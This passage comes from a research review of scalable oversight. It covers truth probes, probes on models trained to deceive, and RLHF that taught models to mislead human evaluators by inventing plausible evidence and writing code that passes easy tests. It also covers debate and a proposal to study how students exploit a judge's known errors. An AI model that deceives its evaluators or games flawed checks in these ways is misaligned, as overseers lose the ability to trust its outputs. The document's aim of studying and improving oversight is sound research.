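The finding doesn't depend on the ratio, however. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for one trained in Alice's prompts. The correct answer was therefore almost as easy to read when the model gave the wrong one. Recovery also rose with the capability of the pretrained model.

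In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and with a transformer of similar size. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again had AUROCs above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones.

Methods that use no labels did less well. CCS and the PCA probe each recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's, CCS recovered 15% and the PCA probe 36%, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to decide which side of each probe meant "true". The main attraction of these methods is that they can learn from questions nobody can label, but training on those questions made them worse.

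### Detecting that something is wrong

An overseer who can't recover the right answer might still want a warning that the model's answer is unreliable. Mallen and colleagues built a detector to give this warning without using any of Bob's prompts. For each question, they collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into one list of numbers. They fitted a normal distribution to the lists from Alice's easy questions and scored each new question by its distance from the centre, adjusted for how the numbers vary together in those lists.

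With the best probes, the distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, averaged over 11 of the datasets. The separation was nearly perfect on most of the arithmetic sets.

The detector's task was to spot Bob's prompts, though, and Bob is often right, so a prompt with his name counted as an anomaly even when his label matched Alice's. The scores were lower on the sets where the models behaved similarly for Alice and Bob, which suggests the detector was picking up a real difference in behaviour. But it still reached 0.90 on the capitals with one kind of probe, so the name itself may have contributed.

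### Labels from documented human misconceptions

Few experiments train models on mistakes that people are known to make. The clearest come from education research, where the aim is to simulate learners. None seems to have run a weak-to-strong experiment that compares a student with a ceiling and reports a PGR.

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 20 wrong rules from research on pupils learning algebra. One is the bracket rule above, and another divides only one side of an equation, so that 3x = 12 gives x = 12. They generated linear equations of 16 types, with step-by-step solutions that were either correct or followed a wrong rule. They first trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on correct solutions until the models solved at least 90% of the equations. They then trained copies of these models, each on 100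 to 3,200 examples of a single misconception.

The models learned many of the faulty rules, but they also applied them where they didn't belong. The better a model reproduced its misconception, the less accurately it solved equations, even equations to which the rule could not apply. Adding correct examples, sometimes only a quarter as many as the wrong ones, mostly fixed this. The model still made the intended mistake but regained its accuracy on other types of equation.

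Training on ten misconceptions together did not cause this harm. With 100 to 800 examples of each, the models learned to reproduce the mistakes, and their accuracy at solving problems correctly rose from 93% to 98%. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model distinguish errors from correct reasoning. These models were meant to solve problems correctly when the prompt asked them to, so the prompt played a role similar to that of Alice's name.

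When the training data contained only final answers, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, however many examples they saw, and less than 1% of the time on three of the rules. Models trained this way on ten misconceptions also became worse at solving equations correctly. A supervisor who marks only final answers might therefore be unlikely to pass on a misconception about method. However, Mallen and colleagues' models did learn wrong rules from one-word labels, probably because they only had to judge an answer already in the prompt, and most weak-to-strong labels are judgments of that kind.

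Other education studies are less directly relevant. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) trains one model to produce the errors a described student would make and another to infer the misconception behind a student's work. *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) found that training on student dialogues made models less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Marking the student data with special tokens restored some of the lost truthfulness, which again suggests that a model confines an error better when the data labels it.

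### When no name marks the error

The truth may be so easy to recover because the prompts mention Bob. Fine-tuning can leave the model's usual way of answering intact and add an exception for prompts that name him. In four of the datasets, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* something is true. A model that answers "yes" about Los Angeles is then reporting Bob's opinion correctly, which probably doesn't require it to lose its knowledge of the truth. The arithmetic prompts don't have this wording, but the best method still recovered between 49% and 88% there.

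A supervisor's misconception would normally come without a name attached to mark it. The student would apply the rule everywhere, as the algebra models did when they had no correct examples to limit it. Mallen and colleagues list training without an obvious marker as future work. The closest they came was varying the wording around the marker, using at least ten templates for each dataset. For one model, Mistral 7B, average recovery across the probing methods fell from 63% to 41%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, but CCS fell from 67% to about zero.

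### When the probe sees only truthful contexts

The probes were also trained on prompts where the model was known to be truthful. Overseers will often have only such prompts to train on, but they can't use them to tell whether a probe has learned the truth or the model's intended answer.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examined this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. For allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained on allies gets the same labels whether it is meant to predict the truth or the prescribed answer. For rivals they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

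Gemma-2-9B was trained with reinforcement learning to answer every rival falsely. At its final layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts, so they ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The model still encoded the truth, but the probes trained only on allies had learned to detect the prescribed answer instead.

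Testing a probe on more ally prompts, which the model answers truthfully, doesn't show whether the probe will fail when the model answers falsely. In a version of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes scored perfectly on new ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Training on both kinds of prompt requires correct labels for cases in which the model answers falsely, and an overseer with many such labels would have less need of a probe.

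Jayabahu's probes did read the truth at earlier layers, as those of Mallen and colleagues had. That supports Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer, but the game states the secret bit outright, so a probe may find a copy of it. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained only on allies scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at the layers sampled. The model in that variant answered allies correctly only 73% of the time, so this isn't a clean test.

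An overseer can't assume that a probe that accurately detects the truth inside a model can also be used to make the model's answers truthful. Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of prompt and added its truth direction to the Gemma model's activations, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. This result covers only the layers and steering strengths tested.

### When training goes deeper

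Light fine-tuning may also have preserved more of the models' knowledge of the truth than heavier training would. When Mallen and colleagues repeated their main test with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the best method's recovery fell modestly, from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. But full fine-tuning on a narrow set of two-choice questions is still much less training than a developer would usually do. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their models did not have to learn the two personas alongside large amounts of other new knowledge.

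*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) went much further in trying to replace what a model holds to be true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all assumed the same false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. One such fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The models used the false facts in related tasks and mostly defended them in debate. When told that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, they changed their answers only slightly.

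Probes trained on general knowledge rated most of the false facts as true and the real ones as false. The exceptions were the most absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity. A persuasive system prompt had a similar effect on the probes without fine-tuning, although models often abandoned the claim when challenged. So a truth probe can reflect what the context asserts even when the model readily abandons it.

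Stricter probes did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell true from false among these and 20 untouched facts, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Training them also required labels marking which of the other implanted facts were false. When a probe did catch a false fact, it may have been responding to the unusual style of the synthetic documents used to implant the fact, rather than to the model's disbelief.

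These results probably overstate how much true knowledge ordinary weak-to-strong training would erase, because a supervisor's labels would not come with thousands of documents supporting a misconception. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a model always retains the truth. Common human misconceptions are plausible, and a developer's pretraining data may already contain many documents that repeat them.

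### Probes on models trained to deceive

Later research has mostly tested probes on models that conceal something, not on models that hold a misconception. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. Only the first case involves a lie that a probe could detect. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

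Checking what a fine-tuned model believes is hard because any test faces the same difficulties as the probe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about training models on synthetic documents, which sometimes implants a belief and sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible.

Cooney and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning 13 models to state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. One type treats the user as a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's replies, none of which read the written reasoning. When a prompt told the original models to lie, these detectors had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy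 on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, it fell to between 0.50 (no better than guessing) and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the models were selected for having beliefs that could be read there.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results for probes trained on the activations of each deceptive model. After the model answered a question about its hidden goal, the researchers removed its written reasoning and asked whether it had responded truthfully. The main probe's median AUROC across eight models was 0.91. The model's own reply to the follow-up question did equally well.

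A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 can still miss most lies when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 40% of the lies. In a set of 1,000 answers containing 50 lies, it would catch 20 lies, miss 30 and wrongly flag 19 honest answers. All four probe designs did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64.

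## Simulated judges that are inconsistent, biased or open to persuasion

A supervisor with a fixed misconception makes the same mistake whatever the student writes. People are less consistent. Someone may prefer one response today and the other tomorrow, lean towards an adviser who is usually right, or accept a false claim because it came with a good argument. Researchers have tried to give simulated judges weaknesses like these, and have tested people to find out which ones matter.

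### Inconsistent annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to simulate the people who compare chatbot responses in RLHF. They wanted a cheap way to try out training methods, so the simulated feedback mainly had to lead to the same ranking of methods as human feedback.

A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 further instructions. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators each chose the better response in every pair. The simplest simulated annotator was a single prompt to GPT-4. It agreed with the majority choice of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker.

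Training revealed a difference between the simulated and human preferences that was not visible in the agreement rate. When a model learns from a reward model, its responses usually improve for a while and then get worse, because it starts to produce whatever the reward model overrates. This over-optimization happened with the crowdworkers' preferences but not with those from the single GPT-4 prompt, where pushing the score higher kept producing better results. A researcher relying on that simulator would have concluded that developers can safely train for much longer than they can.

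Dubois and colleagues suspected that the GPT-4 prompt was too consistent. They measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others by the same kind of annotator, which was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for the prompt. So they replaced the prompt with 13 simulated annotators, five based on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older OpenAI model, with different instructions and examples. One was told to favour long responses and another short ones. This raised the rate to 0.26. They then flipped 25% of the choices at random, which raised it to 0.43, and over-optimization appeared.

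Most of the over-optimization came from flipping some of the simulated annotators' choices. In a test that picked the best of many responses, even the full set of 13 annotators showed no over-optimization without flips, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips did. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the choices and kept 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimization, so the figure doesn't measure how often people choose at random. Flipping also lowers agreement with people. If the 13 annotators match the human majority 65% of the time, flipping a quarter of their choices brings that down to about 58%.

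The simulator worked as intended. Across 11 systems, its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback, or 0.94 across only the systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves. However, it was a poor source of training data. Crowdworkers preferred the responses of a model trained on the noisy simulated preferences to those of a reference model 43% of the time, about the same as before the training (44%). The figure was 50% for a model trained on preferences from the consistent GPT-4 prompt and 55% for one trained on human preferences.

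Random errors by the judges can become systematic errors in the reward model. Under the majority rule, random errors average out, but the reward model learned from only 10,000 comparisons, too few to average out everything. It is also fixed once trained. If noise in the labels leads it to overrate a certain kind of response, it will overrate that kind every time, and a model trained against it can find the mistake.

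The simulated annotators also shared some human biases. People chose the longer response 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. People chose responses containing lists 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators 63%.

In AlpacaFarm, unlike in weak-to-strong experiments, the judge was far more capable than the student. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that nobody building a state-of-the-art model would have such a judge. More recent simulated judges have narrower weaknesses, such as a programmer's habit of running only a few easy tests or a particular set of beliefs about COVID-19.

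### When the student can search for the mistake

Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time. If its errors depend only on the question, the student gains nothing by trying again, because the judge will reject the same answers however the student presents them.

Now suppose that the judge's verdict depends on the argument, and each argument for a wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of being accepted. A student that writes eight arguments and submits the most convincing one gets a wrong answer accepted about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The judge's error rate on a test with one argument per question would still be 20%.

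The search also weakens the student's incentive to be right. If the same judge accepts an argument for a correct answer 80% of the time and one for a wrong answer 20% of the time, a correct answer has a 60-point advantage with one argument per question. With eight, the judge accepts at least one argument for almost every correct answer and for 83% of wrong ones, so the advantage falls to 17 points. With 20, it is about one point. A student that knows the right answer still does slightly better by giving it, but one that doesn't can only do better by improving its argument.

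These figures assume that the student knows which of its arguments will convince the judge, and that each argument's chance of convincing it is independent of the others. In RLHF the student gets this knowledge, imperfectly, from the reward model. Independence fails if, for example, the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers because it knows nothing about 20% of the questions and would believe anything about them. Eight arguments then do no better than one. Real judges are presumably somewhere between this case and full independence. An experimenter building a simulated judge would need to know how quickly its error rate rises with the number of attempts, which can't be worked out from a single error rate.

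Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search more gradually. The student writes an argument, receives a score and becomes more likely to write arguments that score well. It can then apply what it learned to new questions without making eight attempts at each.

### Evaluators who became worse at judging

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with people. They trained models with ordinary RLHF methods, without telling them to deceive or adding any incentive to do so beyond the flaws already in the reward. People judged the models' work from before and after the training.

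One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both tasks have known answers, so Wen and colleagues could check the evaluators' decisions.

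For the reading task, they trained the model with one of two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments on the same kind of question, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two chatbots.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated the judge. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the simulated judge accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The easiest tests were those that most of the original model's programs passed. The simulated judge's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, and higher than the 0.49 between people's verdicts and actual correctness.

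RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved, but the models' accuracy barely changed.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

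The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different set of questions. In the first reading condition, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, though Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, which adds an error whenever the answer was right.

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the condition, made more mistakes on the trained model's work. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049. These evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

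Evaluators' comments suggest that, on the reading questions, the original model often argued for both answers at once or invented evidence that made no sense. The trained model argued consistently for one answer and invented more plausible evidence. In one example, it made up statistics that the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though training had used different tests. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test, while the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set and every test the evaluator wrote. The model had learned to write programs that pass easy tests in general, so human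 evaluators made the same error as the simulated judge.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which counted an output as good only if it was correct. Accuracy went up, and the models misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning therefore probably doesn't produce misleading arguments under every reward.

Wen and colleagues then tested whether a probe could detect the misleading outputs. In earlier work, a similar probe had reached an AUROC of 99.3% on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the programs from ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. They conclude that deception planted by researchers is a poor test for methods meant to catch misleading behaviour that arises by itself. As with the models that Cooney and colleagues surveyed, though, it is unclear whether this model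 internally represented its answers as wrong.

The two models were small, and the evaluators had only minutes to check each program. With an afternoon for each, they would presumably accept fewer wrong ones. But an overseer of a much more capable system would also be short of time, because there would be too much to check.

### Judges who trust an adviser that is usually right

Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had little reason to trust the model. Someone supervising a highly capable system would have good reason to trust it, and that trust can lead to errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. Two relevant tendencies are automation bias, the habit of assuming that a machine's answer is correct, and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already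 believes.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed data from a more optimistic 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. The participants credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. On the factual questions, however, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication.

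Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for part of the gain: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person is sure of 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 75% of the questions, both overall and among those the person doesn't know. Together they score 40% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%, 10 points above the model, even though the person never evaluates the model's answers. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, they score 97%, a gain of only two points. The advantage disappears once models can answer every question their supervisors can. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain the gain in the 2022 experiment on reading passages, which was a different sort of task.

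#### Conversations with the model

Their own first study used questions that people were unlikely to know the answers to, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions. They gave a first answer, talked to the model and then gave a final answer. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Before the conversation, half the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers.

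Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but someone who always accepted the model's own answer would have scored 75%. The probability that participants assigned to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. The log-odds they gave it rose about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong, so the conversations helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Seeing both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, it did make people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by asking in different ways. A more capable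 model might contradict itself less, and a deceptive one could avoid doing so on purpose.

#### Checking the answer online

The second study gave people more time and better pay. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions and could spend about 20 minutes researching each answer online. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, along with its reasoning. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

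The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to be useful, which may be why. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them did better than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the model's answers may have added nothing to what people could find with a web search.

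After the research, people were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a second group, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

Suppose a judge starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the model is right, and raises them by a fifth for each fact it confirms in the model's argument. After five confirmed facts, the odds are about 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88%. But a wrong argument can contain just as many true facts, in which case confirming them should not have changed the odds. A model trained against such a judge could learn to pad its arguments with true statements that are easy to look up.

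Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that web pages are also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case a person with no prior opinion would move towards the wrong answer too.

The finding suggests building simulated supervisors whose errors depend on the student's. Such a judge tends to accept whatever the student already believes, so its labels give the student little new information. In the extreme case, the judge always agrees and its labels are identical to the student's answers, including the mistakes. Training on them would only make the student more confident.

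### Debate before judges with strong beliefs

Debate is meant to help a judge who would otherwise have to take an AI system's word. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so systems trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. If an honest opponent's reply defeats a persuasive false argument 60% of the time, each false argument's chance of success falls from the earlier 20% to 8%, and the best of eight succeeds about 49% of the time instead of 83%. The outcome still depends on how many arguments each side can try. If the honest side can also choose the best of many replies, it should nearly always win.

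Debate relies on a judge who is willing to follow the arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims about the disease that scientific papers had settled one way or the other, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

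In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, with access to reference sources, and the judge could question either one. The comparison was consultancy, in which a single copy argued for an assigned answer that was correct about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before → after | Single adviser: before → after | Gap after |
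|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit as greatest for judges with mainstream views. The gap between debate and the single adviser is larger for that group, but only because the single adviser made those judges worse. The 4.7-point gap for sceptical judges isn't statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the two groups in a model that allows for repeated judgments by the same person (p = 0.13).

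When a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time and sceptical judges 60.9%. Mainstream judges had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one by the end of 22.9% of all their single-adviser sessions and 8.6% of all their debate sessions.

Debate was least effective at correcting judges with strong misconceptions, the case that matters most for this kind of oversight. Among judges who were wrong at first, 61.5% changed to the right answer if their initial confidence was low, 50% if it was moderate and 33.3% if it was high. Single advisers corrected 41.9% of the highly confident ones, though the difference from debate could be due to chance.

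The single adviser was also a weak comparison. A developer who asks a capable model for advice would get the answer the model thinks is right, not one assigned by a coin toss. Recchia and colleagues call this open consultancy, and at the time of writing they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any other oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. They also describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, with weaker language models as judges, in which debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy. Debate did better when the model being overseen was wrong and worse when it was right.

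Finally, Rahman and colleagues prompted their debaters rather than training them to win. Most of the debaters' arguments relied on conflicting evidence, and very few appealed to emotion. The experiment therefore shows how judges with strong beliefs respond to two prompted advocates, but not how they would respond to debaters trained to find the arguments that work best on them. Theorists have proposed debate rules that tolerate a judge who is wrong about some share of the questions, but Rahman and colleagues used an ordinary format.

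### How closely simulated personas match people

Rahman and colleagues also tried to simulate their judges. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' age, gender, education, politics, place of residence and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims. In one version the debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt to it, and in another they didn't know it.

After debate, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues take this as a promising sign that AI judges could supervise advanced AI systems. But it is a problem for an experimenter who wants a judge that errs as people do, because the personas removed errors that people make.

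The agreement rates, which measure how often the simulated judge and the person gave the same verdict on a claim, show a similar problem.

| Method | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

Personas helped with a single adviser but not in debates. Accurate judges also often agree with one another simply because they are right. If a persona judge that is right 78% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time made their errors independently, they would agree on about 61% of the claims. The observed rate of 66.1% is only five points higher. For the judge without a persona, the same calculation gives 58%, ten points below the observed rate. By this rough measure, which allows for accuracy, GPT-4o's judgments were more like the participants' when it had no persona.

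Some of the remaining agreement probably comes from claims that are hard for everyone, so it is weak evidence of shared bias. The overall figure also combines opposite effects in two groups. In debates, personas slightly raised agreement with mainstream judges, from 65.5% to 67.2%, but lowered it with sceptical ones, from 70.4% to 64.8%, so describing a sceptic did not produce a judge that errs like one.

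This fits the finding in *HACHIMI-II* that role-playing reproduced students' abilities badly and training on their actual records worked much better. A simulated judge with realistic errors probably also needs training on human verdicts, including verdicts on persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' two-test rule was a simpler alternative, but it worked because programmers' habits were easy to observe and copy.

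### Separating gullibility from poor judgment

A judge who accepts many false claims may be unable to tell them from true ones, or may simply be inclined to accept whatever anyone says. An accuracy score mixes the two. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates them. It uses the hit rate H, the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate F, the share of false claims that the judge accepts:

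d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate to its position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a judge who can't tell true claims from false ones, and rises as the judge gets better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, is negative for a judge who tends to accept claims and positive for one who tends to reject them.

In Rahman and colleagues' counts, judges with a single adviser sided with a correct adviser in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) and with a wrong one in 144 of 230 (63%). That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.67 and a bias (c) of about −0.66, so the judges were strongly inclined to accept the advice. A judge with the same d′ and no such inclination would be right about 63% of the time, compared with the judges' 60%, so making them more sceptical of all advice would have raised their accuracy by only about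 three percentage points. Most of the problem was that they were poor at telling good advice from bad.

Mainstream judges had a d′ of 0.52 and sided with 71% of the wrong advisers, while sceptical judges had a d′ of 0.83 and sided with 53%. A simulated judge that matched only the overall accuracy would miss this difference, and an AI system could learn different things from training against each kind of judge. These figures are rough, since people judged several claims each and started with their own opinions.

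One proposal would bring this kind of measurement into debate. One debater is fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of human choices from more than 130 psychology tasks, to learn which framings and shortcuts sway people. The other debater is an ordinary model that argues honestly. A third model, trained on the same collection, estimates how likely each statement is to exploit a human bias. If the estimate is above a threshold, such as 0.7, the third model either withholds the statement or shows it to the judge with a warning.

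Human judges would rate the truth of every statement, and their confidence in each rating, before choosing a winner. Researchers could then calculate both d′ for single statements and meta-d′, which measures how well a judge's confidence separates right ratings from wrong ones. If meta-d′ is much lower than d′, the judge can often tell true from false, but their confidence is a poor guide to which ratings are right. Such a judge is poorly suited to methods that trust confident labels, such as filtering a weak supervisor's labels by confidence.

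The proposal sets out a design and reports no experiment. It builds the biases into a debater and a monitor, and uses people as judges. A natural next step would be to fine-tune a simulated judge on the same human choices, then compare its d′ and c with people's to see whether its errors have the same make-up. The main uncertainty for all these versions is whether a model that predicts the choices in Psych-101, which come from short laboratory tasks such as gambles and logic puzzles, can also predict which paragraph of a long argument will mislead someone. A debater trained to win would also learn to use whatever the monitor fails to flag.

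### Measuring what a student loses to a persuadable judge

None of the three groups (Dubois and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues) trained a strong student on the verdicts of a weaker, persuadable judge and measured how much of the student's ability survived. Wen and colleagues came closest, with a fallible judge, a student trained to get its approval, known answers, and another student trained on the true reward, which serves as the strong ceiling.

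They don't report a PGR, which would require the training reward's accuracy as a supervisor on the same questions as the two students. The students' accuracy barely rose when the reward was fallible, but it did rise when the reward was correct. The fallible judge therefore probably recovered little of the available improvement, measured against the model before training, as in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' "recovery". The student trained with that judge changed mostly in how convincing it was.

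In a full experiment, the judge would read the student's arguments during training, and the experimenter would track the judge's accuracy throughout. In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's accuracy is a fixed number in the PGR formula, but a persuadable judge becomes less accurate as the student gets better at persuading it. Suppose the judge is right on 70% of the student's answers at the start and 55% at the end, while the student's accuracy stays at 65% and the ceiling is 85%. The PGR is −0.33 when calculated with the judge's initial accuracy and 0.33 when calculated with its final accuracy. The student appears to beat its supervisor at the end only because it has made the supervisor less accurate.

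## Teaching the student how its supervisor errs

Students trained against persuadable judges had to learn by trial and error what would convince the judges. An experimenter can also tell the student in advance what its judge gets wrong. This idea comes from *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems that Anthropic's Alignment Science team published for other researchers in January 2025.

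### The true reward and the faulty reward

The proposal involves two ways of scoring an answer. The true reward, R*, depends on whether the answer is actually correct. The faulty reward, R, is the score that developers can obtain and train on, such as the verdicts of human judges, and it contains systematic errors. If both are 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, R − R* is 1 when the judges accept a wrong answer, −1 when they reject a right one, and 0 when their verdict is correct. The student's average reward in training is then

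average R = average R* + average (R − R*)

A student can raise its reward by answering more questions correctly or by giving more wrong answers that the judges accept. The second method works reliably only if the student can predict the judges' mistakes, but then it is often easier. On a question that the student solves half the time, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, while a wrong answer that the judges are certain to accept earns 1. Anthropic compares this to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and may learn to give answers that get high marks even though the student knows they are flawed. So the same R could be a useful training signal for a student that doesn't understand its judges and a harmful one for a student that does.

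To study this, Anthropic suggested four steps:

1. Deliberately introduce systematic errors into R* to produce R.
2. Make sure the student understands the errors, for example by explaining some of them in a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each question).
3. Train the student on R, with or without an oversight method, such as adding debate or training only on answers that R is very likely to have scored correctly.
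4. Score the student on R*.

Experimenters can control two things that vary freely when a small model is the supervisor. They can change the pattern of errors while keeping the number fixed, as Burns and colleagues did with their six label sets. They can also set how much the student knows about the errors by explaining them, which can make up for the student's lack of practice at predicting small models' mistakes, a concern Burns and colleagues raised.

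A student trained on R can search for answers that trigger the errors, which it can't do with fixed labels. Experimenters can also isolate an oversight method's effect by running the same training with and without it. And because they made R by adding errors to R*, any difference between a student trained on R and one trained on R* comes from those errors, apart from chance variation between runs.

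### One loophole taken through the four steps

Suppose the task is a set of maths problems with known answers. The student solves 50% of them before training and 80% after reinforcement learning on R*, so the strong ceiling is 80%.

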